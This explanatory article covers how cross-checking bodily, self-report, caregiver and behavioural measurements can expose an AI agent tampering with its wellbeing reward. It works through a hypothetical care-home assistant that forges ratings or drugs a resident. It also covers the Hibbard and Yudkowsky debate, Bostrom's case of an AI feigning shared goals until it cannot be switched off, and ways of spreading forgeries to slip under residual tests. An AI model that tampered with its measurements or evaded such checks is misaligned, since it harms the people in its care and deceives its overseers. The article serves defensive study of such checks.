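# Cross-checking many measurements of a person's condition to detect tampering

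## What is measured, and who might tamper with it?

Cross-checking means comparing several measurements of the same thing to see whether they agree. Auditors compare ledgers with bank statements, and doctors compare a patient's account with blood tests. The same method might help detect tampering by an AI agent, a program that takes actions on its own in pursuit of a goal. Developers who give an agent the job of improving someone's wellbeing also have to give it some measure of success. If the agent can raise that measure without helping the person, it may do that instead. A false reading in one measurement ought to conflict with the others, so comparing them could expose it.

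No instrument measures wellbeing directly. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and even if they agreed, observers would still have to judge it from outward signs such as a pulse, an answer to a question or a half-eaten lunch. These signs reflect the person's underlying state, meaning the condition of their body and mind, but inferring that state from them takes guesswork. For example, a slow pulse reading can result from calm, fitness, heart medicine or a loose strap.

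An agent's reward is the score that its developers train or instruct it to increase. When they compute that score from measurements, the agent earns its reward for the measurements themselves, whatever the developers intended. This is often harmless, because the easiest way to get a nurse to write "cheerful" on a form is to cheer the patient up. It matters when the agent can get the same entry more easily some other way.

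### Four channels and one resident

In a hypothetical care home, a woman wears a wristband and rates her day from 0 to 10 each evening. A nurse also rates her at the end of the shift, and the home logs her meals, walks and telephone calls. An AI assistant plans her activities, files these records and drafts requests for the staff and the doctor to approve. Software turns each of the four sources into a score out of 10, and the average is the assistant's reward. On an ordinary, rather lonely day, the scores are 5 from the wristband, 4 from her own rating, 5 from the nurse's rating and 4 from the log, so the reward is 4.5.

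Each source is a channel, meaning a route by which information about the person reaches the evaluator. The evaluator is whoever or whatever judges how she is doing.

| Channel | In the care home | What it picks up | Who or what can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily signals | Wristband | Pulse, skin temperature, sleep | A loose strap, another person's wrist, a software fault, fever, medicine |
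| Self-report | Her daily rating | What she is able and willing to say about how she feels | The wording of the question, politeness, poor memory, whoever enters the answer |
| Caregiver observation | The nurse's rating | How she seems to someone who looks after her | A rushed shift, the nurse's expectations, anyone who can edit the form |
| Behavioural record | Log of meals, walks and calls | What she did | Staff who fill it in late, software that stores it, anyone who arranges a walk for the sake of the entry |

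The last column includes both accidents and interference, which can look the same from the readings alone. It also includes both changes to the record and changes to the woman, and this second distinction matters more.

In channel tampering, someone or something falsifies a reading, report or record while the person's underlying state doesn't change. The resident enters a 4 and the assistant, which has access to the file, stores an 8, although her day was no better. The reward rises from 4.5 to 5.5, and her rating is now much higher than everything else known about her that evening would suggest.

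Tampering through the person means changing her body or mind so that untampered channels show improvement without a gain in wellbeing. Suppose the assistant drafts a request for a sedative, citing restlessness, and a busy doctor signs it, though the person has no condition that the drug treats. She sleeps longer, her pulse slows, she stops asking why her son hasn't rung, and she rates the day 7. The nurse finds her settled and also writes 7. If the wristband score rises to 7 as well and the log stays at 4, the reward is 6.25, which is higher than the forgery produced, and every figure in it is genuine. The log might show a change if she is too drowsy to walk. The example depends on her not needing the drug, since a sedative before a frightening operation can be good care.

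An agent can tamper with measurements without intending to deceive anyone. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward after each, and adjusts so that actions with higher rewards become more frequent. For example, a fault in the home's software might fill in any missing self-rating with the resident's best score of the week. If the assistant happens not to ask her for a rating on some bad evenings, it receives a high reward on those evenings, and training makes the omission a habit. The program doesn't need a concept of lying for this to happen, and chatbots trained on users' approval have learned to please users in much the same way. A more capable agent might also work out the trick in advance and use it on purpose, and the stored ratings would look the same in both cases.

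### An old argument about smiling faces

Bill Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed rewarding machines for signs of human happiness as an alternative to governing them by laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He argued that laws are ambiguous and that a machine much cleverer than people would find the loopholes, so it should instead have human happiness as its goal. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as the source of their reward. The powerful machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as reward. Hibbard suggested adding measures of quality of life such as health and wealth.

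So the plan had several channels from the start. Hibbard also saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might receive reward when unhappy people died. He wanted the machine to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, raised a more general objection on a mailing list in May 2003. He argued that "euphoride", his name for an imagined happiness drug, would meet such a machine's goal, and so would an immense number of tiny mannequins with happy expressions. The mannequins are a form of channel tampering because they give the recogniser false faces, while the drug tampers with the measurement by altering the person.

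In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had described a crude reflex that nobody should call intelligent. He argued that a truly intelligent machine would build a model of the world and use it to foresee long-term effects. It would learn that happiness goes with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and that unhappiness goes with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. Hibbard gave himself as an example. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his understanding of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

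That reply works against addictive drugs that eventually make people miserable, because the misery would show in the same faces and voices, and a far-sighted machine would count it. It doesn't work against a drug that permanently keeps people looking and sounding content. The machine uses its model of the world only to predict which actions lead to reward, and in Hibbard's design the reward still comes from people's expressions.

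The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter asking whether Hibbard's machine would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction because the machine would have to be clever enough to take over a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. In a message to Yudkowsky that June, he added that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, hard-wired recognition of expressions would be more accurate than any person's.

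Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, replied that telling two pictures apart is easy, but knowing which of them people want to count as a smile is hard. Suppose the training set labels a few smiles as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. A rule that accepts molecular smiley faces and a rule that rejects them both fit every example, because the set contains no molecular smiley faces. The labels therefore don't determine which rule the machine learns, which depends on how it generalises.

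Yudkowsky then argued that Hibbard's plan would fail even with a perfect recogniser of human smiles. The plan would seem to work while the machine was weak, because pleasing its programmers would be its only way to get smiles. Once it had the power, it could wire people's faces into a permanent smile. Hibbard had by then revised the plan, proposing in 2004 that expressions of human agreement should reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would counterfeit this added signal too, by mass-producing things that resemble programmers saying yes.

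Hibbard was right about recognition, since a machine able to rebuild a galaxy can surely tell a badge from a face. But with the drug or the wired-up smile, a living person really is smiling, so better recognition would only confirm the reading.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine achieving its goal in a way its makers never intended. John Danaher summarises the examples for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology. A superintelligent machine told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into a grin. If the programmers forbid it from manipulating the muscles directly, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to "make us happy", it can implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres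 and leave them running.

All three count as tampering through the person, because each alters the body and the readings then accurately reflect the altered body. They differ in how much evidence a cross-check could find. A frozen grin looks like happiness on camera, but the person's words, pulse and friends' accounts may all conflict with it. Electrodes in the pleasure centres could change the face, the voice and the answer to "how are you?" together.

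Bostrom also answered Hibbard's objection that such a machine would have to be stupid. He argued that it might understand perfectly well what its makers meant and still have no reason to act on that, because its final goal is the one they wrote down. It would use that understanding mainly to pretend to share their intended goal until they could no longer switch it off. Danaher is wary and thinks the assumptions behind this patient deception make it significantly less plausible. The care-home sedative example does not depend on those assumptions, because it requires only a score, a drug and a hurried doctor.

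### What existing systems read, and what they are after

The care-home assistant combines two features that appear separately in today's products and trials. Several consumer assistants read many channels at once, but their makers do not describe rewarding them when a user's readings improve. Some health programmes learn from a reward based on a person's measurements, but they can do little more than send messages.

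Google's Health Coach assistant left preview and became available worldwide on 19 May 2026, first to subscribers with eligible Fitbit devices and Pixel watches. It uses the data users choose to share, which can include fitness, sleep, nutrition, menstrual cycle, location and, in the United States, medical records. Users also self-report their goals, injuries and routines in conversation.

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health in January to a small group of early users, who could connect medical records and apps that track food and exercise (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). It released the service generally in the United States on 23 July. According to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), adults can connect their medical records and Apple Health, which passes on data from wearables and other apps. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, reported the Android version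 in November. Microsoft opened a waiting list for a similar service in March. Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Copilot Health*, list data from more than 50 wearable devices and records from over 50,000 American hospitals and other providers. Those records include summaries of medical visits, which are the closest thing in any of these products to the nurse's rating.

OpenAI says it does not train its foundation models on connected health data or on conversations that use it, and Microsoft says it does not train models on Copilot Health information. In its launch announcement, Google promises only to keep Fitbit users' health data out of its advertising business.

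The programmes that learn from reward are mostly research trials, and the largest of those described here is also Google's. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users in 2024 and gave some of them a daily message picked by a learning algorithm. It had twelve options: six themes, such as planning or social opportunity, each in the morning or the afternoon. Its reward was

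*r* = (*y* − *y*₀) / *y*₀

where *y* is the number of steps in the 24 hours after the message and *y*₀ is that person's usual number before the study, matched for time of day and for weekday or weekend. Someone who normally walks 5,000 steps and then walks 6,000 earns the algorithm 0.2. After two months the people who received its messages were walking 210 steps a day more than those who received none. They did not differ significantly from people whose messages came at random or by a fixed rule.

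Lee and colleagues call the step count a proxy for physical activity, and the formula would give the same reward for steps logged by a band on a dog's collar. An algorithm that can only choose among twelve friendly messages is unlikely to cause that to happen. The assistant in the care home has more ways to tamper because it can edit files and draft prescriptions.

Other programmes apply related methods to different problems. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses app notifications for people with high blood pressure who eat too much salt. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* describes MiWaves, a programme to help young adults cut down on cannabis. Twice a day, an algorithm decides whether to send a prompt, and users report their own sleep and drug use.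 Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues tested how adaptive text messages affected mood and anxiety in a trial of 1,121 adults, reported in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (2025).

A diabetes-prevention programme in rural India comes closest to rewarding an algorithm for what people say about themselves. Chadwick, Jaswal and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mobile Health Intervention (mDiabetes) to Reduce Diabetes Risk Behaviors*, studied 1,048 adults in 2022. Each week the algorithm sent every participant in one group two health messages and two questions about their habits and risks, and it earned a reward when the answers raised that participant's score. A message that taught people which answer to give would have earned the same reward as one that got them walking. The final interviews showed no sign that this happened.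 People in the algorithm's group were no more likely to report half an hour of daily exercise than those who received messages on a fixed schedule, and their body mass index, which field workers calculated from measured height and weight, was no different.

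## How does disagreement reveal tampering?

Channels that haven't been tampered with still never agree exactly, so an evaluator has to work out how much disagreement is too much. The standard calculation assumes that all the readings reflect a single underlying state and finds the state that fits them best. The evaluator then examines the residual, the part of the readings that the fit doesn't explain. Engineers use the same calculation to find faulty meters on power grids.

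### Fitting one state to four readings

For each channel *i* the model is

*yᵢ* = *bᵢx* + *eᵢ*

where *yᵢ* is the reading and *x* is the underlying state, squeezed into a single number. The loading *bᵢ* is the distance the reading moves when the state improves by one unit. Everything else that moves the reading, such as a loose strap or a nurse in a hurry, goes into the error *eᵢ*. It is simplest to count readings as departures from the channel's usual level, so that an unremarkable evening gives a row of zeros.

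The evaluator sees only the readings and has to estimate *x* from them. Least squares picks the value that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by the variance of that channel's error so that noisy channels count for less. When all the loadings are 1 and all the error variances are equal, the estimate is the average of the readings.

Suppose that the care-home scores from the lonely day, 5, 4, 5 and 4, are the resident's usual levels. On another evening with the same true scores, the assistant stores a 6 in place of her self-rating of 4. With the self-rating listed first, the departures from her usual levels are (2, 0, 0, 0), and the fitted state is 0.5. Subtracting the fitted state from each departure leaves residuals of (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The false score has raised the fitted state, so the three untampered channels look half a point too low. The squared residuals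 add up to 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 3.0.

Whether 3.0 is a lot depends on how large the errors in honest readings usually are. If the errors have a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 0.5, the evaluator divides 3.0 by 0.5² and gets a test statistic of 12. If the errors are also independent and follow a bell curve, the statistic for honest readings follows a chi-square distribution. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, here three (four readings minus one fitted state). A standard table, *Upper tail probabilities of chi-squared distributions*, gives a 5% threshold of 7.81 for this case, which honest readings exceed one time in twenty. The forgery's statistic of 12 is well above that threshold. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, however, the statistic is only 3 and the same forgery passes.

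Both figures leave out the evening's random error, which can hide a forgery or make it more obvious. *Differentially Private Communication of Measurement Anomalies in the Smart Grid* (2024) gives the general rule that corrupted grid-meter readings produce a non-central chi-square distribution, which is shifted toward higher values than the honest one. By this rule, the care home forgery has about an 84% chance of crossing the threshold when the standard deviation is 0.5, and about 27% when it is 1. Honest evenings cross it 5% of the time in either case, so a home with 40 residents could expect two false alarms a night.

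Psychologists apply a version of this to questionnaires, treating each answer as a channel. *Practical Person-Fit Assessment with the Linear FA Model* (Ferrando, Vigil-Colet and Lorenzo-Seva, 2016) compares five measures of how well one person's answers fit a linear model of this kind. Two of them worked well together in simulations and on real data, but according to the paper, researchers almost never run such checks on individuals. *Careless responding detection revisited* describes a related index, the amount that one respondent adds to the model's overall misfit. In earlier work, this index did well at identifying people whom researchers had told to fake bad answers. These methods compare self-reported answers only with each other, so someone who shifts every answer by the same amount can still fit the model.

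### Noticing a conflict and naming the false channel

The evaluator can tell from a statistic of 12 that the readings conflict, but not which of them is false. Grid engineers usually compare the individual residuals next. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) describes a routine that divides each residual by the standard deviation it would have if no reading were false. Engineers suspect the reading with the largest result if that result exceeds 3.

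With four equal channels, a residual's standard deviation is √¾, or about 0.87, times that of the error. When the error's standard deviation is 0.5, the forged self-rating scores 3.46 and the other three channels each score −1.15, so the routine identifies the right channel. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes the next step: remove the suspect reading and refit the rest, repeating until no score exceeds the threshold. Here the second fit uses three zeros and returns the estimate of the resident's state to 0.

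This works because one false reading faces three honest ones. The outcome changes when the assistant raises more channels by 2 points each:

| Departures | Fitted state | Test statistic | Largest normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 12 | 3.46, on the false channel |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 16 | 2.31, on all four channels |
| (2, 2, 2, 0) | 1.5 | 12 | 3.46, on the only honest channel |

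With two forgeries, the readings conflict even more clearly than with one, but nothing shows which readings are forged. Two readings that are falsely high on an ordinary evening look exactly like two that are falsely low on a good one. With three forgeries, the routine discards the only genuine channel, and the remaining readings agree perfectly on the wrong answer.

In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) use the theory of error-correcting codes to explain why detecting tampering is easier than identifying which channels are false. Suppose that any two different underlying states would produce readings that differ in at least *d* channels. If honest readings contain no error, the evaluator can detect tampering in up to *d* − 1 channels, but can recover the true state only if fewer than *d*/2 are false. In the care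 home, all four channels respond to the state, so *d* is 4, and the evaluator can detect up to three forgeries but correct only one.

Aircraft navigation also needs more measurements to isolate a bad signal than to detect one. A GPS receiver needs four satellites to work out its position in three dimensions. According to the FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, part of the American aviation regulator's manual for pilots, the receiver needs five to detect a corrupt signal and six to isolate that signal and keep navigating without it. The care-home model has only one unknown, so one channel gives an estimate, two can reveal a conflict and three can show which channel is wrong.

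An agent that understands the test can also spread its forgery across several channels. Raising two channels by 1 point each lifts the average, and so the reward, by the same 0.5 as raising one channel by 2. The residuals are then (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and even with the smaller error the statistic is only 4, well under the threshold. Detection therefore depends as much on how many channels the agent can alter as on the size of the forgery.

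### When a majority is enough

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out how much outside evidence an agent needs when some of the rewards it observes are false. In their model, the agent moves among a limited number of situations, each with a true reward, but in corrupt situations it may observe a different reward. (They call the situations "states", which are unrelated to the person's underlying state.) In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

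An ordinary reinforcement learner learns the value of a situation only by being in it. The robot learns the value of showering from a sensor that fails in the shower, and nothing it observes elsewhere contradicts the reading. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent learn about one situation while it is in another, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

Their Theorem 19 allows for some situations to be known to be safe, meaning that everything the agent observes from them is true, and assumes that at most *q* of the others are corrupt. The agent can then learn the true reward of every situation in a finite expected time if it can observe each one either from a safe situation or from more than 2*q* situations. An observation from a safe situation gives the true reward directly. Without one, the agent has at least 2*q* + 1 observations, of which at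 most *q* are false. The true observations all agree and are in the majority, so the agent can take the most common value. Three observations are therefore enough if one situation may be corrupt, and five are enough if two may be.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the idea with two situations, A and B, whose rewards are each 0 or 1. At most one situation is corrupt. From each situation, the agent observes that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. These must be the true rewards, because otherwise both observations would be wrong and both situations corrupt. An ordinary learner sees only A's reward of 0 from A and B's reward of 1 from B. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, both 0 if B is corrupt, or both 1 if A is. The learner can exclude only the case in which A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.

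The example has only two observers, which doesn't meet the theorem's condition of more than 2*q*. It still works because the two happen to agree. If they had disagreed, the agent would have known that one was corrupt but not which, and would have needed a third observer to break the tie.

The theorem assumes that whether an observation is false depends on where the agent is when it makes it. Four channels read in one room on one evening may therefore all belong to the same situation, although it is roughly right that four channels can outvote one forged file. The theorem more closely fits several separate occasions for learning how a particular evening went, such as when the resident entered a rating on the assistant's tablet, told her son about the evening on the telephone, and filled in a paper form with a visiting doctor. The three together are enough if the assistant can corrupt only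 one of them, and the doctor's form alone is enough if the assistant certainly can't affect it.

Honest channels also agree only roughly, but the true observations in the theorem agree exactly, so in practice a residual test has to replace the vote. Everitt and colleagues apply their assumption mainly to sensory faults and suggest that a supervisor's misjudgements probably need a different analysis. They still expect agents that draw on several sources of evidence to be the safest, because they most easily meet the theorem's conditions.

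### Checks over time and against a person's own baseline

A forgery too small to distinguish from noise on one evening may be detectable over a week. Mishra and colleagues give an example with three noisy sensors, one of which an attacker controls. One disagreement is weak evidence of tampering, so they look for two sensors whose readings stay consistent with a shared running estimate over a long enough period. The care-home forgery that passed with a statistic of 3 would reach 9, which is over the threshold, if the assistant repeated it for three evenings and the evaluator averaged the readings. This assumes that the errors on different evenings are independent.

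Hospital laboratories look for sudden jumps by comparing a patient's result with the previous one, a comparison called a delta check. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, set limits for 19 blood measurements at a Barcelona hospital so that 90% of ordinary changes fell inside them. They applied the limits to 43 reports that staff already knew were wrong because the sample had been mislabelled or contaminated by a drip. Potassium, the best single measurement, flagged 64% of the reports that included it, and the limits together flagged all 43. The measurements differed in which errors they detected best. Glucose flagged 68% of the contaminated samples but only 25% of the mislabelled ones, while creatinine flagged 48% of the contaminated samples and 83% of the mislabelled ones.

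Five measurements were enough to catch every error, but each limit also flags a tenth of ordinary results. If these false alarms were unrelated, about 41% of honest reports would trigger at least one. A jump also doesn't prove a mistake. The *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society* list changes in the patient's condition or treatment among the causes, along with blood from the wrong patient.

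The order in which measurements change can also hint at tampering. *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data* (Alavi, Bogu and colleagues, 2021) compared people's overnight heart rates with their own earlier levels. Among those who caught COVID-19 and developed symptoms, the alerts came a median of three days before the symptoms. *Relationship Between Sleep Quality and Mood* (Triantafillou, Saeb and colleagues, 2019) followed 208 adults for six weeks. The review *Tinnitus Measured in Everyday Life* reports that study's standardised effects as 0.344 for sleep on the next day's mood and 0.132 for mood on the next night's sleep. So if a resident's ratings rise sharply and her sleep improves only a week later, or never, an evaluator has some reason to look at the file. That reason is weak on its own, because these findings are averages. Of the 66 people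 with symptoms in the COVID-19 study, five had their first alert only after the symptoms began and eight had none. Stress, alcohol and travel also set off alerts in people who weren't infected.

Some people rate every day a 9 and others never go above 5, so it helps to compare each person with their own past. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, describe a method for spotting a return of depression in daily ratings. A baseline period gives the person's mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Each later rating *y* becomes *z* = (*y* − *μ*)/*σ*, and a running score *E* combines it with earlier ones:

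*E*(today) = 0.9 × *E*(yesterday) + 0.1 × *z*

An alarm sounds when *E* passes a fixed limit, which is 0.55 with their settings. They expect one false alarm in about 370 observations. If the assistant added 2 standard deviations to the resident's rating every evening, *E* would pass the limit on the fourth evening.

A real recovery would set off the same alarm, so to detect tampering it makes more sense to chart the residual, the gap between her rating and the level the other channels support. Schreuder and colleagues use a similar method to allow for context. It predicts each day's rating from unpleasant events and the day of the week, then charts the difference between the prediction and the rating. In simulations it detected depression up to 13 observations sooner than the plain method, with about the same rate of false alarms.

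All of this relies on a sound baseline. *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, which charts patients' movements by GPS, used ratings from clinicians and patients to confirm that the baseline weeks were stable. In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, participants were already coming off antidepressants during the baseline period, and the paper warns that the method is less sensitive if restlessness is rising from the start. An assistant that has inflated the ratings since its first day causes a worse problem, because the inflated level becomes the resident's normal. If the home keeps updating the baseline, the assistant can also raise the ratings a little at a time, and the baseline will rise with them.

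### What the check takes for granted

To do this calculation, the evaluator needs to know how honest channels normally relate to one another, including how closely they agree in practice. Suppose the resident takes a heart medicine that halves the wristband's response, so that its true loading is 0.5, while the evaluator's model still sets it at 1. On her best evening in months, she improves by 4 points, and the honest departures, wristband first, are (2, 4, 4, 4). The squared residuals again add up to 3.0, and with the smaller error the statistic is again 12. The evaluator would investigate the wristband for tampering even though its reading is honest.

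The check also needs a limit on how many channels can be false. This limit can't be worked out from the readings and has to come from knowing who can write to each channel. Without it, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent can't tell a world with no corruption from one in which everything is consistently corrupt. The care-home assistant files all four records, so a single fault in its permissions could make all four false, and a vote among them would then be useless. Keeping the nurse's form on paper in a locked drawer would improve the check more than adding a fifth sensor to the same system.

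Lastly, errors in different channels must not move together. A nurse who sees the resident's forged 6 before writing her own rating may rate higher than she otherwise would, and her honest rating then supports the forgery. The FAA warns pilots that faulty devices used to rebroadcast GPS signals during aircraft maintenance can give an aircraft a wrong position without any warning, because the receiver's consistency check is only partially effective against them. Signals that go wrong together can still fit a single position. In the care home, raising all four channels by 0.5 increases the reward by 0.5, as the original forgery did, but leaves every residual at zero.

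## How well do honest measurements of one person agree?

A cross-check works only if honest channels agree fairly closely. The care-home calculations used an assumed figure for this agreement, but researchers have measured it for many pairs of channels, usually as a correlation, *r*. Two measurements that rise and fall in perfect step have an *r* of 1, and two that move independently have an *r* of 0. For measurements of one person's stress, mood or quality of life, *r* is often below 0.5 and sometimes close to 0.

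### A watch and its wearer

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared smartwatch data with the wearers' own reports. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch for about three months and answered four short surveys a day on their phones. The largest analysis covered 781 students. In each survey they rated statements such as "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7, and each morning they rated how well they had slept. The watch recorded their hours of sleep and, every three minutes, produced scores from 0 to 100 for stress and remaining energy ("body battery"). Garmin calculates both scores from movement, heart rate and heart rate variability (the variation in time between beats).

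The researchers averaged the scores over the half-hour around each survey. They then made the comparison that a cross-check on one person depends on, testing whether students had higher stress scores than their own average when they felt more stressed than their own average.

| Self-report | Watch measurement | Students | Standardised association | Students whose link runs the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
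| Stress | Stress score | 730 | 0.026 | about 35% |
| Tiredness | Body battery | 781 | −0.082 | about 17% |
| Sleep quality | Hours of sleep | 709 | 0.26 | about 6% |

A standardised association can be read much like a correlation. When a student's reported stress rose by one standard deviation, the watch's stress score rose by 0.026 of a standard deviation. The figure for tiredness is negative because a fuller battery should mean less tiredness. The last column is an estimate from the spread of individual results in the researchers' model, which assumes a bell curve. For roughly a third of the students, more reported stress went with a lower stress score from the watch.

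Each extra point of self-reported stress went with an increase of half a point on the watch's 100-point scale. Time of day mattered far more, with stress scores about 19 points higher at midday than in the morning. The researchers tried 15 ways of lining up the watch data with the surveys, and the link between the two stayed small in all of them.

Siepe and colleagues offer several explanations. The heart speeds up with excitement as well as worry, so the watch may score excitement as stress. People may also use "stress" to mean something with no fixed bodily counterpart. In an earlier study with the same model of watch, stress scores stayed high after a vaccination even in people who reported no side effects. The measurements also have faults. More than half of the stress scores fell in the range that Garmin labels as rest, and they were cut off at its upper limit of 25. The students mostly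 reported little stress, which left little variation for the watch to track.

A laboratory test of the same watch suggests that its heart measurements aren't the main problem. Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, had 60 people do restful and mentally stressful tasks while wearing the watch and a chest strap. The watch's stress score differed between rest and stress and correlated with the strap's heart measurements, but it barely predicted how stressed people said they felt, and heart rate alone predicted this better.

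*Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables* (Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 39 adults over three months. Their overnight heart rate variability averaged 63.5 milliseconds when they reported stress and 63.1 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Timing may explain part of the gap, since *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life*, a review of smartphone surveys, describes bodily and felt stress as distinct processes on different timescales.

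Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, examined the gap between bodily signals and reported feelings more closely. In their study, 51 people viewed 56 emotional pictures for six seconds each. After each one, they rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt and how intense their reaction was. Instruments recorded their pupil width, heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The researchers then looked for a few underlying dimensions that would account for both the ratings and the bodily signals.

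They found two patterns in the measurements. The first accounted for 29% of the variation and combined reported feeling with all three bodily signals, so feelings and bodily signals partly moved together. The second accounted for 25% and came almost entirely from the bodily signals, with the ratings contributing less than 1%. It resembles the orienting response, an automatic reaction to anything new or important. The bodily signals also didn't agree well with one another. Pupil width and skin conductance each followed the reported intensity, but neither predicted the other from picture to picture.

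A cross-check that reduces a person's underlying state to one number would treat some honest measurements as conflicting. For example, if an unexpected visitor walks into the lounge, a resident's pulse and skin may react together while her mood stays the same.

### People who rate the same person

Psychologists have decades of data on how well different people's reports about the same person agree. *The Validity of the Multi-Informant Approach* (De Los Reyes, Augenstein and colleagues, 2015) combined 341 studies in which parents, teachers and young people themselves reported on the young people's mental health. The average correlation between informants was 0.28. It was slightly higher for outward problems such as aggression (0.30) than for inward ones such as anxiety (0.25).

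Reports on adults agree better. ASEBA's *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology* describes how Thomas Achenbach and three colleagues searched 51,000 articles and found usable correlations in 108. When adults and people who knew them answered matching questions, the average correlation was 0.43 for inward problems, 0.44 for outward problems and 0.68 for substance use. When the two questionnaires differed in content, the average fell to 0.30.

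*Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures for people living with dementia* (Griffiths, Smith and colleagues, 2019) has the data closest to the care-home example. It covers 726 residents in 50 English care homes, 377 of whom could rate themselves. Staff and relatives answered the same five questions about the residents, on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Residents' overall scores correlated at 0.18 with those from staff and 0.45 with those from relatives. The scores from staff and relatives correlated at 0.60 with each other.

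The largest gap was over self-care. Among residents, 76% reported no problems with it, while only 14% of staff and 10% of relatives thought the resident had none. Some residents may not have recognised their difficulties. Others may have truthfully answered that washing and dressing gave them no trouble, because staff did both for them.

Staff and relatives can rate the same person differently because they use different standards. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia*, found a correlation of 0.35 across 1,054 pairs of staff and family ratings from 86 care homes. Relatives rated the resident's quality of life as poor in 28% of cases, while staff did so in 11%. In interviews, staff tended to judge by the care they were giving, while relatives compared the resident with the person they used to know.

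The choice of questions also affects agreement. Robertson and colleagues used a 31-item dementia questionnaire that covers mood and memory. Griffiths and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.37, between staff and relatives on the same questionnaire. Their figure of 0.60 came from the five-question form, which asks about things an onlooker can see. *Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations* reports that patients and caregivers agreed most on mobility.

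Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, reviewed 96 studies in which people with dementia and their caregivers both rated the quality of life of the person with dementia. The pooled intraclass correlation, from the six studies that reported one, was 0.30. Unlike *r*, this measure also falls when one rater always scores higher. It was 0.36 when caregivers guessed what the person would say and 0.26 when they gave their own view, although the margins of error overlap. Caregivers giving their own view usually rated the person's quality of life lower than the person did, and the gap was widest in severe dementia.

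Agreement can be better in other illnesses. *Neurocognitive impairment and patient-proxy agreement on health-related quality of life evaluations* covers 500 people with brain tumours and their partners, relatives or other caregivers. A comparable index of agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, even though more than four-fifths of the patients had some cognitive impairment.

### What weak agreement costs

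A simple two-channel check shows what these correlations mean for detection. The evaluator first expresses each channel in standard deviations, so that both have a variance of 1. The difference between them then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2*r*, and its standard deviation is

√(2(1 − *r*)).

Suppose the assistant raises the resident's self-rating by 2 standard deviations, and the evaluator sounds an alarm whenever the difference falls outside the range that contains 95% of differences on evenings without tampering. That range extends 1.96 standard deviations of the difference on either side of zero.

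If the channels correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.63 and the limit is 1.24. The forgery is well over that limit, so the check catches it about 89% of the time. If they correlate at 0.28, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the limit is 2.35, which is larger than the forgery. The check then catches it only when chance disagreement adds enough in the same direction, about 38% of the time. At 0.026, the correlation for stress, the check catches it 30% of the time.

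| Correlation | An example | Forgeries caught by comparing the channels | Forgeries caught with the second channel weighted | Real alarms if 1% of evenings involve tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | Felt stress and a watch | 30% | 52% | 6% |
| 0.28 | Two informants on a child | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| 0.60 | Staff and relatives on five questions | 61% | 71% | 11% |
| 0.80 | Hypothetical | 89% | 92% | 15% |

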